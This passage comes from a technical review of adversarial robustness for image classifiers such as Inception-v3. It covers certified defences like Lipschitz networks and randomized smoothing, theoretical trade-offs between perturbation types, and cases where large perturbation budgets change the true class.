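At 2/255, the wide network looks less robust than the normal one, but its true robust accuracy could be anywhere from 60.3% to 74.6%, because the verifier timed out on many images. Provability also comes with much lower clean accuracy. At 8/255, the networks' clean accuracy is about 30 points lower than that of the network Mądry and colleagues trained against PGD, which has no proof of robustness.

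Verifiers can have bugs too. In the main track, eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one wrong answer or left out a required counterexample; the winner did so once. The organisers accept a claimed proof unless another tool finds a valid counterexample, so some errors may go unnoticed.

None of these results comes close to proving an ImageNet accuracy for a network like Inception-v3, even under changes of one grey level. A better verifier wouldn't change much for the ordinary Inception-v3, because attacks with a budget of 2/255 leave almost no images correctly classified.

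### Networks built with small Lipschitz constants

Designers can also limit a network's slopes from the start, rather than bounding them once the network is finished. If no layer can increase the distance between two inputs, the product of the layers' constants is at most 1. One way to do this is to keep the weight matrices orthogonal, so that they don't stretch their input. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) reports that this adds little to training time.

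The guaranteed ℓ2 radius is then the smallest lead divided by √2. A lead of 0.2 gives 0.14, or 36/255, a standard radius in this research. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of ten years of such networks, notes that the certificate requires only one forward pass. However, the constraint has to hold by construction. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* enforces it only at randomly sampled points, and therefore describes its robustness as empirical.

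A small Lipschitz constant is easy to get but useless by itself, since a network that gives every image the same scores has a constant of zero. It is hard to keep the constant small while separating 1,000 classes by a wide enough margin, and the main criticism of the approach has been its poor accuracy on ImageNet. *LipNeXt* (2026) made progress by scaling these networks to billions of weights. Its certified accuracy on ImageNet, the share of images with both a correct label and a proof, was 8% higher than in earlier work at a radius of 1 and 3% higher at 36/255.

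These radii are small for photographs. A radius of 36/255 covers a change of one grey level in 1,296 colour values, and a radius of 1 covers the same change in 65,025, about a quarter of the values in Inception-v3's input. The smaller radius, 0.14, is less than half of the 0.32 that Carlini and Wagner needed on average to give an image any wrong label on the undefended Inception-v3, so an ordinary network probably already withstands changes of 0.14 on many images, although nobody can prove it. A radius of 1 is about three times that average, so a guarantee at that radius is much stronger evidence of a gain in robustness.

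## Guarantees from added random noise

A verifier has to analyze a network's layers, which limits it to small networks. Randomized smoothing avoids this analysis by classifying many noisy copies of an image and taking the most frequent label. A small change to the image changes the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so it can't change the vote much, regardless of the network used. The guarantee applies to the voting procedure, not to the network alone.

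### PixelDP on Inception-v3

Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, built the first certified defence for ImageNet and tested it on Inception-v3. They named it PixelDP after differential privacy, a theory for protecting the records in a database. A randomised computation is differentially private if changing one record hardly changes the probabilities of its possible outputs. PixelDP treats the image as the database and its pixels as the records. If A_k(x) is the noisy network's score for class k, between 0 and 1, then for any altered image x′ within distance L of x,

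E[A_k(x)] ≤ eᵃ · E[A_k(x′)] + b

The constants a and b depend on the amount of noise. Applying the inequality to the leading class k and to every other class i shows that the label can't change if

E[A_k(x)] > e²ᵃ · max over i ≠ k of E[A_i(x)] + (1 + eᵃ)·b

Lecuyer and colleagues used a = 1 and b = 0.05. With these values, the leading class needs an average score of about 0.90 if one other class gets all the remaining score.

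The researchers started from a pretrained Inception-v3 with 77.5% clean accuracy and put an autoencoder, a small network that learns to reproduce its own input, in front of it. They added the noise after the autoencoder's first convolution, which they constrained so that it can't increase the ℓ2 distance between two inputs. The guarantee still holds after any later processing, so Inception-v3's design didn't have to change, but it needed 20,000 more training steps to cope with the noisy images.

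The version built for L = 0.1 had 68.3% clean accuracy and 59% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.09. The version built for L = 0.3 had 57.7% clean accuracy and 40% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.2. A radius of 0.09 is only enough to change about 530 of an image's 268,203 colour values by one grey level each. It is also less than a third of the average change that Carlini and Wagner needed to fool the undefended network.

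The defence did much better under attack than it guarantees. Under Carlini and Wagner's attack, with changes of ℓ2 length 0.5, the undefended network had 11% accuracy and the L = 0.1 version had over 60%. A stronger attack might narrow the gap between measured and guaranteed accuracy, but much of that gap comes from a loose bound.

### The largest radius that the votes can prove

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found the exact bound for Gaussian noise. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise on each colour value, p_A the probability that the network gives a noisy copy the label A, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. The vote still goes to A after any change with an ℓ2 length below

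R = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the bell-curve function Φ used earlier. The proof looks for the worst network that fits the observed probabilities:

1. A change of length r moves the centre of the cloud of noisy copies from x to a point r away.
2. Suppose an opponent may design the network, provided that it gives the label A to a share p_A of the first cloud. The opponent wants A to be as rare as possible in the second cloud.
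3. The best strategy is to assign A to the points where the first cloud is densest relative to the second. (This is the Neyman–Pearson lemma from statistics.) For two Gaussian clouds of the same shape, this ratio depends only on a point's position along the line between the centres. The worst network is therefore linear, with a flat boundary at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from x.
4. Moving the cloud by r towards this boundary lowers A's share to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ). By the same argument, the runner-up's share rises to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + r/σ).
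5. A wins as long as its share is the larger of the two, which is the case for r < R.

If the runner-up gets all the remaining votes, the radius is σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Ford and colleagues got the same formula for the distance to the nearest error by assuming a linear network. Here a linear network is the worst case, so the bound holds for every network.

For example, σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01 give a radius of R = 0.25 · (2.326 + 2.326) ≈ 1.16. On a 224 by 224 pixel image, the noise has a typical length of about 194, or 167 times the radius.

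No proof that uses only p_A and p_B can give a larger radius, because the opponent's network could exist. The new formula is a large improvement over PixelDP. With PixelDP's noise for L = 0.1 (a standard deviation of about 0.25) and a leading score of 0.90, it gives a radius of about 0.33. The true radius can still be larger, since real networks are rarely the worst case. Cohen and colleagues construct a classifier whose vote never changes, even though the theorem certifies a radius close to zero.

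### Estimating the probabilities

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a deep network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies and take the most frequent label as a guess for A.
2. Classify 100,000 new noisy copies and count how many get that label.
3. From the count, compute a lower limit for p_A that is wrong with a probability of at most 0.1%.
4. If the limit is above one half, report the label and the radius σΦ⁻¹(limit). Otherwise abstain.

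If 99,000 of the 100,000 copies get the label A, the lower limit is about 0.989. With σ = 0.5, the radius falls only from 1.163 to about 1.145.

The number of samples also limits the radius. Even if all n copies get the same label, the lower limit for p_A is only 0.001^(1/n), so the radius is at most 1.5σ with 100 samples, 3.2σ with 10,000 and 3.8σ with 100,000. A million samples would raise the maximum only to about 4.3σ, so certifying a much larger radius requires more noise, which makes the images harder to classify.

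Predicting a label without certifying it takes much less computation. Using 100 noisy copies of each image, Cohen and colleagues' ResNet-50 took 0.15 seconds per image and reached 65% accuracy, although it abstained on 12% of the images. An attacker can also force abstentions by making the vote nearly tied, even with a change slightly smaller than the certified radius.

In use, the system may receive an image that an attacker has already altered. If the certified radius around that image is larger than the attacker's budget, the classifier must give the original image the same label. That label can still be wrong, because the certificate proves only that changes within the radius don't affect it.

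### Certified accuracy on ImageNet

The network has to recognise very noisy images, which ordinary training doesn't prepare it to do, so Cohen and colleagues added noise to the training images of their ResNet-50. In tests reported by *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026), three older smoothing methods certified only 10% to 13% of CIFAR-10 images at an ℓ1 radius of 0.5, about the level of random guessing, when the network had trained without noise. They certified 56% to 70% when it had trained with noise.

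Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, combined random noise with adversarial training. Their attack lowers the average probability that the network gives the correct class over several noisy copies of an image. An earlier attack instead raised the average loss. Suppose two copies give the correct class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the attacker lowers the second to 0.001. The average loss rises from 1.2 to 3.5, but the average probability falls only from 0.50 to 0.45. An attack on the average loss can therefore be wasted on copies that the network already gets wrong. The new training raised certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 from 49% to 56%. It takes more computation because each attack step needs up to eight noisy copies, but certifying an image takes no more.

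Another approach is to remove the noise before classification. In *Denoised Smoothing*, Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020) put a denoising network in front of an unchanged, pretrained ResNet-50. This raised certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 from 4% to 33%. They trained the denoiser first to restore the original image, and then to make the classifier give the same label as it gave without noise. A denoiser trained with other classifiers reached 31%, so the defender doesn't need the classifier's weights. The team also certified four commercial image-labelling services, including Google's. To save money, they used only 100 noisy copies per image, which limits the radius they could certify to about 0.38 at their noise level.

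Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used an existing diffusion model as the denoiser. As in DiffPure, the purification defence described earlier, α sets the amount of noise that the model expects. It has to match the smoothing noise:

σ² = (1 − α)/α

An α of 0.8 gives σ = 0.5 on the diffusion model's pixel scale from −1 to 1, or 0.25 on the usual scale from 0 to 1. The system multiplies the noisy image by √α, runs the denoiser once and classifies the result. It runs the denoiser only once because the usual many steps add realistic details that may belong to another class.

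Unlike DiffPure's reported accuracy, a certified accuracy can't fall when someone finds a better attack, because it doesn't depend on any attack having failed.

The table gives certified accuracy by ℓ2 radius, with clean accuracy in brackets. Each entry uses the best noise level for that radius, so no single classifier achieves every figure in a given row.

| Method | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 3.0 |
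|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 trained with noise, 2019 | 49% (67%) | 29% (57%) | 12% (44%) |
| ResNet-50 with adversarial training, 2019 | 56% (65%) | 37% (54%) | 20% (40%) |
| Denoiser and pretrained ResNet-50, 2020 | 33% (60%) | 6% (38%) | – |
| Diffusion model and pretrained BEiT, 2022 | 71% (83%) | 38% (77%) | 13% (60%) |
| Diffusion model and retrained BEiT-v2, 2025 | 74% (79%) | 56% (79%) | 29% (68%) |

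BEiT is a large transformer with 88.6% clean accuracy before smoothing, so part of the progress in 2022 came from a better classifier trained on more data. Training the denoiser on the full range of noise also helped. In a CIFAR-10 test at σ = 0.5, the classifier labeled 72.3% of images correctly after denoising by a diffusion model trained this way, compared with 60.1% for one trained only at that noise level. The 2022 method's advantage over earlier ones disappears at a radius of 3.0, where the best earlier method had reached 23% certified accuracy. Carlini and colleagues suspect that the diffusion model invents content when the noise is very strong.

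In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) addressed this weakness by retraining the classifier. During training, they adjusted the noise so that the denoiser's mistakes confused the classifier as much as possible. Their 74% result has a margin of error of about 9 points because they tested only 100 ImageNet images. They reached 68% with ordinary retraining on denoised images, so the advantage at this radius is uncertain. The gains at the larger radii of 1.5 and 3.0 are similar, at 7 points each.

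*Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) returns to several denoising steps, with σ between 1.0 and 2.0. Taking five votes instead of one raised certified accuracy but lowered clean accuracy.

### The cost of a certificate

Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds on one graphics processor to certify an ImageNet image. At about this rate, *RRISE* (2026) estimates that certifying all 50,000 validation images would take over 1,500 GPU-hours. Diffusion denoisers are much larger than a ResNet-50. Carlini and colleagues used only 10,000 noisy copies and report a time of 1.5 seconds per image, in batches of 32. One certificate takes about four hours if that is the time for each copy, or about eight minutes if it is the time for each batch.

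Two methods from 2026 replace most of the sampling. *RRISE* trains a second network to predict the result of the vote, then calibrates its predictions so that the radii are valid with high probability. Such calibration normally guarantees validity only on average over similar images, which is weaker than a separate error limit for each image. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* calculates how the noise spreads through a linear approximation of the network, and reports certification nearly ten times faster, with higher certified accuracy than standard smoothing. Its guarantee depends on how well it controls the approximation error, since networks can be far from linear over so much noise.

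### Certifying a pretrained Inception-v3

This procedure can use an existing copy of Inception-v3 unchanged, because the theorem makes no assumptions about the network. Without a denoiser, the certificates would probably be poor. Inception-v3 mislabelled most of the ImageNet-C images with Gaussian noise, and the pretrained ResNet-50, which has similar clean accuracy, had a certified accuracy of 4% at a radius of 0.5.

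None of the denoising studies tested Inception-v3, but the ResNet-50 result suggests it would reach about 33% at a radius of 0.5 with the 2020 denoiser. A diffusion model would probably do better, though Inception-v3 would be unlikely to match BEiT's 71%. PixelDP shows that further training on noisy images also works, but its 59% is for a radius of only 0.09.

### Why the guarantee is weak for ℓ∞ changes

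Dividing an ℓ2 radius by the square root of the number of colour values gives an ℓ∞ guarantee. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, that square root is about 388, so the radius of 1.16 from the example guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only 1.16/388 ≈ 0.0030, or 0.76/255. This is less than one grey level, so the certificate doesn't cover a change of one level in every colour value.

Covering the usual perturbation budget of 4/255 requires an ℓ2 radius of 6.1. With 100,000 samples, the noise's standard deviation σ would have to be at least 1.6, or over 400 grey levels on a 256-level scale, even if every noisy copy got the same label.

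Another kind of noise might seem to offer a way out, but two results from 2020 suggest otherwise. Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, consider any noise distribution that guarantees robustness to ℓp changes of size ε for every possible network, with p > 2. They prove that for 99% of the colour values, the average squared noise must be at least of the order of

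d^(1 − 2/p) · ε² · (1 − γ)/γ²

Here d is the number of colour values and γ is the lead of the top class over the runner-up. For ℓ∞ changes, the exponent of d is 1, so the standard deviation must grow with √d, as it does when an ℓ2 guarantee is converted to an ℓ∞ one. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) reaches a similar conclusion for noise drawn independently for each value, for which Gaussian noise has essentially the best dependence on d.

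If the extra pixels in a larger image only show the same scene at a higher resolution, the noise needn't eventually hide the content, contrary to what Blum and colleagues conclude. Cohen and colleagues point out that averaging each block of 2 by 2 pixels halves the noise. An image with twice the width and height can therefore tolerate twice the noise, which doubles the certified ℓ2 radius. But √d also doubles, so the ℓ∞ guarantee stays the same. The theorem also requires noise that works for every network, so a proof that uses more knowledge of a particular network could do better.

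### Other norms, rotations and brightness

Other noise distributions can certify other classes of perturbation. For ℓ1 changes, PixelDP used Laplace noise, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than Gaussian noise. In the CIFAR-10 comparison above, uniform noise gave 69.8% certified accuracy at an ℓ1 radius of 0.5, while two methods with Laplace noise gave 55.7% and 60.4%. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes noise that is stronger in some directions than others, which certifies a stretched region instead of a ball.

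For a geometric change, the classifier can randomise the transformation instead of the pixels. *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (2022) cites one such method, transformation-specific smoothing (TSS). The same principle applies to brightness. If an attacker adds the same amount to every colour value, the classifier can vote over copies with further random brightness shifts. Successive shifts add up, so Cohen and colleagues' theorem applies to the amount of the shift, provided that no colour value reaches the end of the scale. If the random shifts have a standard deviation of 20 grey levels and 99% of the copies get the same label, the label is safe against any shift of up to about 46 grey levels. A shift of that size has an ℓ2 length of about 70, or 60 times the radius in the earlier example, but the guarantee covers only uniform brightness shifts.

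Rotations are harder because rotating a digital image twice doesn't give exactly the same result as rotating it once by the combined angle. Each rotation computes new colour values between the old pixels, and some content may leave the frame. A certificate for rotations must therefore also bound the effect of these errors on the vote.

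## Why resistance to one kind of change does not imply resistance to another

A network that withstands every change in one perturbation class can still fail on another, because the two classes contain mostly different changes. The features that stay reliable under one class may be the ones the other disrupts.

### How little the classes overlap

An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, each between 0 and 1. Two common perturbation limits for robust ImageNet networks are an ℓ∞ norm of 4/255 and an ℓ2 norm of 3.

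| Change to the image | Largest change, in grey levels | ℓ2 length |
|---|---|---|
| Every value by 4 grey levels | 4 | 6.1 |
| Nine values over their full range | 255 | 3 |
| Half-black, half-white image, shifted by one pixel | 255 | 26 |
| The same image, rotated by one degree | 255 | about 23 |

Changing every value by 4 grey levels stays within the ℓ∞ budget but produces twice the ℓ2 distance allowed. The ℓ2 budget allows nine values to change over their full range, which is 64 times the ℓ∞ budget.

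Shifts and rotations lie far outside the small ℓ∞ and ℓ2 balls. If the left half of an image is black and the right half white, a one-pixel shift changes all 672 values in one column from one end of the 0-to-1 scale to the other. This change has an ℓ2 length of √672, or about 26. Photographs have softer edges, but many more of them.

The first two rows are extreme cases, but the two sets don't share many typical changes either. A random change from the ℓ∞ set has an ℓ2 length of about 3.5, and a random change of ℓ2 length 3 moves about 4% of the values by more than 4 grey levels.

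Some protection carries over because a limit on a change's size in one norm also limits its size in the other. Resistance to changes of ℓ2 length 3 covers ℓ∞ changes of just under 2 grey levels, and resistance to ℓ∞ changes of 4 grey levels covers an ℓ2 length of only 0.016. Beyond these limits, training or a proof for one class of changes does not determine whether the classifier resists the other.

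### One strong feature and many weak ones

Making a linear classifier more resistant to one kind of change can make it less resistant to another. For example, suppose two linear classifiers each have a lead of 1. The first puts a weight of 1 on a single value, and the second puts a weight of 0.01 on each of 10,000 values. Both are at an ℓ2 distance of 1 from the boundary. The ℓ∞ distance is 1 for the first but only 0.01 for the second, because many small changes add up. The ℓ1 distance is 1 for the first and 100 for the second, because a change concentrated on one value has little effect on the second classifier's score.

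Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, prove that no classifier of any kind can escape this conflict on a certain artificial task. The task comes from the work of Tsipras and colleagues described earlier, and has one strong feature x₀ and d weak ones that are useful mainly when added up. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability:

x₀ = y with probability p₀, and −y otherwise

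xᵢ = ηy + noise, for i = 1 to d, with η = α/√d

The noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and α is a constant.

The first theorem in "Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations" concerns an attacker who can make either ℓ∞ changes of size 2η or ℓ1 changes of size 2. On the data distribution the paper constructs, every classifier's error rate, averaged over the two attacks, is at least 1/2, which is the error rate of a classifier that always gives the same label.

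The proof needs only two changes. One subtracts 2ηy from every weak feature, which gives the weak features the distribution they would have under the opposite label. The other reverses the sign of the strong feature, x₀. After the first change, an input with the label +1 has a strong feature that usually points to +1 and weak features that point to −1. After the second, an input with the label −1 has the same distribution. The classifier can't tell the two cases apart, so any answer is right for one and wrong for the other. Its accuracies under the two changes therefore add up to 100%, and an attacker with a wider choice of changes can't raise them.

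Let d = 10,000, α = 2 and p₀ = 97.7%. Each weak feature then has a mean of 0.02 times the label, and the ℓ∞ budget is 0.04. The sum of the weak features has a mean of 200 in the direction of the label and a standard deviation of 100, so its sign is correct with probability Φ(2), or 97.7%. An ℓ1 change of 2 lowers the mean to 198, which makes almost no difference, but an ℓ∞ change of 0.04 lowers it by 400, to −200.

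| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Under ℓ∞ changes of 0.04 | Under ℓ1 changes of 2 | Average under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong feature only | 97.7% | 97.7% | 0% | 48.9% |
| Sum of the weak features | 97.7% | 2.3% | 97.6% | 49.9% |
| Both combined | 99.3% | 30.2% | 68.8% | 49.5% |
| Always the same label | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The third row uses the sign of 3·sign(x₀) + 0.02·Σxᵢ, a rule Tramèr and Boneh designed for slightly different perturbation budgets. It has the highest clean accuracy of the four, but under attack it only divides the accuracy losses differently among the kinds of change.

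The conflict depends on which two norms are compared. As d grows, the ℓ∞ change needed to reverse the weak features shrinks towards zero, while the ℓ1 change grows without limit. The ℓ2 change stays at 2α (4 in this example), compared with 2 for the strong feature, so the difference in robustness between the two kinds of feature is less clear under ℓ2. Tramèr and Boneh extend the argument to other pairs of norms ℓp and ℓq with 1/p + 1/q = 1 and p below 2.

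*TaFD* (2026) makes a related argument about colour changes. For small budgets, the extra loss that an ℓp attacker can cause is the budget times the gradient's dual norm. For a colour attacker, only the part of the gradient along the directions of colour change counts. Training against colour changes therefore turns the gradient away from those directions, while training against ℓp changes pushes it towards a different optimum, and training against both produces a compromise. The argument relies on the gradient at the original image, so it is less informative about larger changes, over which the gradient varies.

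### Rotations

For their second theorem, Tramèr and Boneh arrange the features in a grid, like pixels. The strong feature now has a mean of y and a standard deviation of 1/α. All the weak features have the same distribution, so moving them changes nothing. A small rotation or shift is therefore useful only for moving the strong feature to one of N positions. With shifts of up to 3 pixels each way, N is 7 × 7 = 49.

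A classifier can resist rotations by ignoring all N positions and adding up the remaining weak features, but ℓ∞ noise then defeats it. If it relies on the strong feature instead, the attacker can hide that feature among its neighbours. With enough neighbours, the attacker can usually also find a weak feature that looks like a strong one for the opposite label and move it into the strong feature's place.

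By the theorem, the average error over ℓ∞ changes of 2η and these rotations is at least 1/2 minus a term that shrinks like 1/√N. Tramèr and Boneh estimated the bound numerically for α = 2, N = 49 and at least 200 weak features. In that case, a separate classifier for each attack can keep the error below 10%, but any single classifier has an average error of at least about 42.5% across the two attacks.

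Swapping one feature with another is a crude model of rotation, because a real rotation moves all the pixels together and blends neighbouring values. But the swap does capture one difference between the attacks, which is that a rotation mostly moves existing values, while noise changes them in place.

### Mixing two attacks

Tramèr and Boneh also consider an attacker who combines two kinds of change on the same input, using a fraction β of the budget for the first and 1 − β of the budget for the second.

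Against a linear classifier, mixing two ℓp attacks works no better than using the stronger attack alone, because the mixture's effect on the score is a weighted average of the effects of the two full attacks. The same holds for a network that is linear throughout both sets of allowed changes.

Combining ℓ∞ and ℓ1 changes can defeat a non-linear classifier. An example is the same task with d = 10,000 and α = 2, but with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03 and an ℓ1 budget of 3. The combined rule from the table keeps at least 65% accuracy against an attacker who must choose one type of change for each input. An attacker who can mix them can use two thirds of the ℓ∞ budget to move the mean of every weak feature to zero, and a third of the ℓ1 budget to set the strong feature to zero. The input then contains no information about the label, so no classifier can do better than chance.

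Adding noise to a rotation can help the attacker even against a linear classifier. Suppose the correct label leads by 1.1, and that the full noise budget and the best rotation would each lower the lead by 1. Neither flips the label alone. If the best rotation only swaps the strong feature with its neighbour, it uses 2 of the 49 positions in the noise budget and leaves 96% of it available. Combining the rotation with the remaining noise lowers the lead by about 1.96, which is enough to flip the label. A classifier can therefore resist each kind of change separately on every image and still fail against their combination.

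### What the theorems leave open about photographs

These results are about an artificial task. Tramèr and Boneh point out that such tasks are much simpler than real data and do not necessarily imply that adversarial examples are inevitable in practice. They suggest instead that current networks learn superficial patterns that share some of the task's properties. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) reads too much into the theorems when it treats the conflict as a fundamental limitation, with ℓp noise and rotations as a classic example.

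The conflict disappears if the input has 100 more values, each equal to half the label plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. When the label is +1, their sum has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. An ℓ∞ change of 0.04 lowers the mean to 46, and an ℓ1 change of 2 lowers it to 48, so the sign of the sum is right over 99.99% of the time under either attack. The theorem holds only because the original task has no such features.

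Photographs almost certainly have such features, since people can still label them after either kind of change. Only experiments can show whether networks learn to use these features. In Tramèr and Boneh's tests on CIFAR-10, networks trained against two classes of change at once lost some accuracy, but far less than the theorems would suggest.

### Guarantees that cover the norms in between

Protection against two very different norms does extend to the norms between them. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Provable robustness against all adversarial ℓp-perturbations for p ≥ 1*, assume that a classifier keeps its label under every ℓ1 change up to ε₁ and every ℓ∞ change up to ε∞. They consider budgets where neither set contains the other, which requires ε₁ to lie between ε∞ and d·ε∞. The label is then also safe under every ℓ2 change shorter than

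√(ε∞² + (ε₁ − ε∞)²/(d − 1))

A similar formula holds for every other norm between ℓ1 and ℓ∞. A change falls outside both guarantees only if it moves at least one value by more than ε∞ and has a total size of more than ε₁. The shortest such change moves one value by just over ε∞ and spreads the rest of the total evenly over the others.

For a 224 by 224 pixel image with ε₁ = 255 and ε∞ = 4/255, the formula gives an ℓ2 radius of about 0.66. Dividing ε₁ by √d, without using the ℓ∞ guarantee, gives almost the same number, so the general result adds little in high dimensions.

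The result for affine classifiers, which are linear classifiers with a constant added to the score, is much stronger. Such a classifier has a flat boundary. If two sets of images both lie entirely on one side of it, every mixture of them lies there too, for the same reason that mixed ℓp attacks gain nothing. The largest ℓ2 ball that fits inside all these mixtures has a radius of approximately

√(ε₁ · ε∞)

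With the budgets above, this is √(255 · 4/255) = 2, three times the general figure. It also doesn't depend on the number of pixels.

A network built from ReLU units is affine within each of many small regions. Croce and Hein show that the stronger formula still holds if ε₁ and ε∞ are the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ distances to the nearest region border or class boundary. In an ordinary network the nearest border is very close to the image, which makes the guaranteed radius tiny, so they trained small networks with a penalty that pushes the borders away. Their CIFAR-10 network had 53% clean accuracy, and verifiers proved 35% of test images safe against all three of ℓ1 changes up to 2, ℓ2 changes up to 0.1 and ℓ∞ changes up to 2/255. With the other training methods they compared, verifiers proved at most 2% of images safe.

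Some evidence suggests that the stronger, affine formula also describes larger networks. In *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single ℓp-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, Croce and Hein (2021) trained copies of a CIFAR-10 network with different pairs of ℓ1 and ℓ∞ budgets, all with the same product ε₁ · ε∞. The general formula gives these copies ℓ2 radii from 0.13 to 0.44, while the affine formula gives them all about 0.62. Under attack, the copies were nearly equally resistant to ℓ2 changes, so the affine formula is a reasonable rule of thumb, though not a guarantee.

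This doesn't contradict Tramèr and Boneh, because Croce and Hein start from a classifier that already resists both ℓ1 and ℓ∞ changes. No such classifier exists for the larger budgets on the artificial task. *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training* (2024) finds a trade-off in training between provable robustness to ℓ2 and ℓ∞ changes, even though these norms are neighbours, and proposes ways to train for both. These formulas also don't help against rotations, since turning the black-and-white image by one degree makes a change of length 23, far beyond a radius of 2.

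### When the allowed changes include real ones

A perturbation budget large enough to cover every kind of change can include changes that turn the object into something else. A network that keeps its original label after such a change is wrong, so enlarging the budget does not solve the problem.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, distinguish two failures. A network is too sensitive if a small change to an image alters the network's label but not the label people would give, as in the usual adversarial example. It is too invariant if a small change alters the label people would give but not the network's. In one of their examples, changing 20 pixels turns a handwritten 3 into a 5, but the robust networks still output "3".

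In two edited ImageNet photographs, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple took a change of ℓ2 length 19, and replacing a hermit crab with a strawberry took 22. Random noise of the same length left the animals visible. Brightening a 224 by 224 image by 0.1 everywhere is a change of length 39, yet the goldfinch would still be recognizable. A network that resists every change of length up to 39 must therefore classify the pineapple as a goldfinch. A network that resists only changes shorter than 19 may still fail when the picture gets brighter, so no single radius avoids both errors.

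A better measure of distance would fix this, but it would have to place every picture closer to all pictures of the same class than to any picture of another class. Anyone with such a measure could label a new picture perfectly by comparing it with one known example of each class. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that finding the measure is as hard as solving the classification task.

In a test on MNIST, researchers allowed each pixel to change by up to 102 grey levels (an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4). A program altered 100 digits to resemble another class, and one of the researchers altered 50 by hand. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and original digits. At least 70% of them agreed on a new label for 37% of the digits altered by the program and 88% of those altered by hand.

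A proof guaranteed that one of the networks would keep the correct label for at least 87% of the test digits under any change within this budget. On the 100 automatically generated images, the network gave the original label 96% of the time, but its label matched people's only 63% of the time. On the manually made images, its label matched people's 12% of the time. The proof was correct, but under its definition the original label was still right even after the digit had become a different one.

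Adversarial training had a similar effect. When people altered digits within a budget of 0.3 so that the correct label changed, an undefended network agreed with the new label 33% of the time, while a network trained with PGD at that budget never did. This comparison used only a few dozen images.

Such networks can still do well on ordinary test images, because the test set contains few pictures halfway between two classes. The test set may also contain features that are very robust and predict the label, but only within that dataset. For example, the number of bright pixels helps to identify an 8 in MNIST and hardly changes under noise, though it has little to do with what makes a digit an 8. These features are the counterpart of the fragile patterns that Ilyas and colleagues described. Training on rotated and shifted digits made the networks agree with people more often, but those trained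 for large perturbation budgets still did worse than an undefended network.

The problem also appears on CIFAR-10 at the usual budget of 8/255, so it is not limited to MNIST, where budgets are far larger than for photographs. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained a network that kept 73.7% accuracy under AutoAttack, and examined the 2,629 attacked images it got wrong. They judged that 727 of these no longer fitted their original label, because they showed either no clear object or an object of the wrong class. Leaving out those 727 images raises the network's score to 79.5%. If people would label all the remaining attacked images correctly, human accuracy on the whole test would be about 90%, close to the limit the team predicted for ever larger networks.

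The three people who labelled the images were all members of the team, so the 90% is a rough estimate. Their accuracy was about a quarter lower on the attacked images than on the unaltered versions, so much of the gap comes from the attack. But the attack doesn't explain all of it, because they also mislabelled more than a tenth of the unaltered versions.

Yeats, Darwin and colleagues (2024), in *Do Counterfactual Examples Complicate Adversarial Training?*, used a diffusion model to turn CIFAR-10 images and photographs of house numbers into nearby images of another class. Ordinary networks usually gave the new label, while adversarially trained ones tended to keep the old one. The robust networks were also more likely to mislabel an unaltered training image if it had a close neighbour of another class. One weakness is that the main check that the edits had really changed the class was whether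 ordinary networks gave the new label, and those networks also change their labels for edits that mean nothing to people.

For ImageNet, the risk that a change alters what the image shows depends on the budget and the size of the object. An ℓ2 change of length 3 can alter only about 33 pixels by 0.3 in each colour, which is enough to hide a tiny object but not a goldfinch that fills the frame. An ℓ∞ budget of 16/255 is less clearly safe. Tramèr and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which a patterned change of this size made a cat look like a shower curtain, which is also an ImageNet class.

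## What happens when a network trained for one kind of change meets another

In experiments on photographs, training against one kind of change often gives a network some protection against others, but it can also weaken the network against them. In *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained many copies of a ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet classes, each against one type of attack with one limit on the size of the change. They tested every copy against 32 attacks of five types: ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 changes, elastic warping, and changes to the frequency values that a JPEG file stores. Each type had six or seven limits, each double the one before.

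Training against elastic warping had the worst side effects. The warping attack's budget, ε, limits how many pixels each point may move in each direction before the attack smooths the movements. Training against warps with ε of 4 or more generally raised accuracy under warps of that size but lowered it under every other type of attack.

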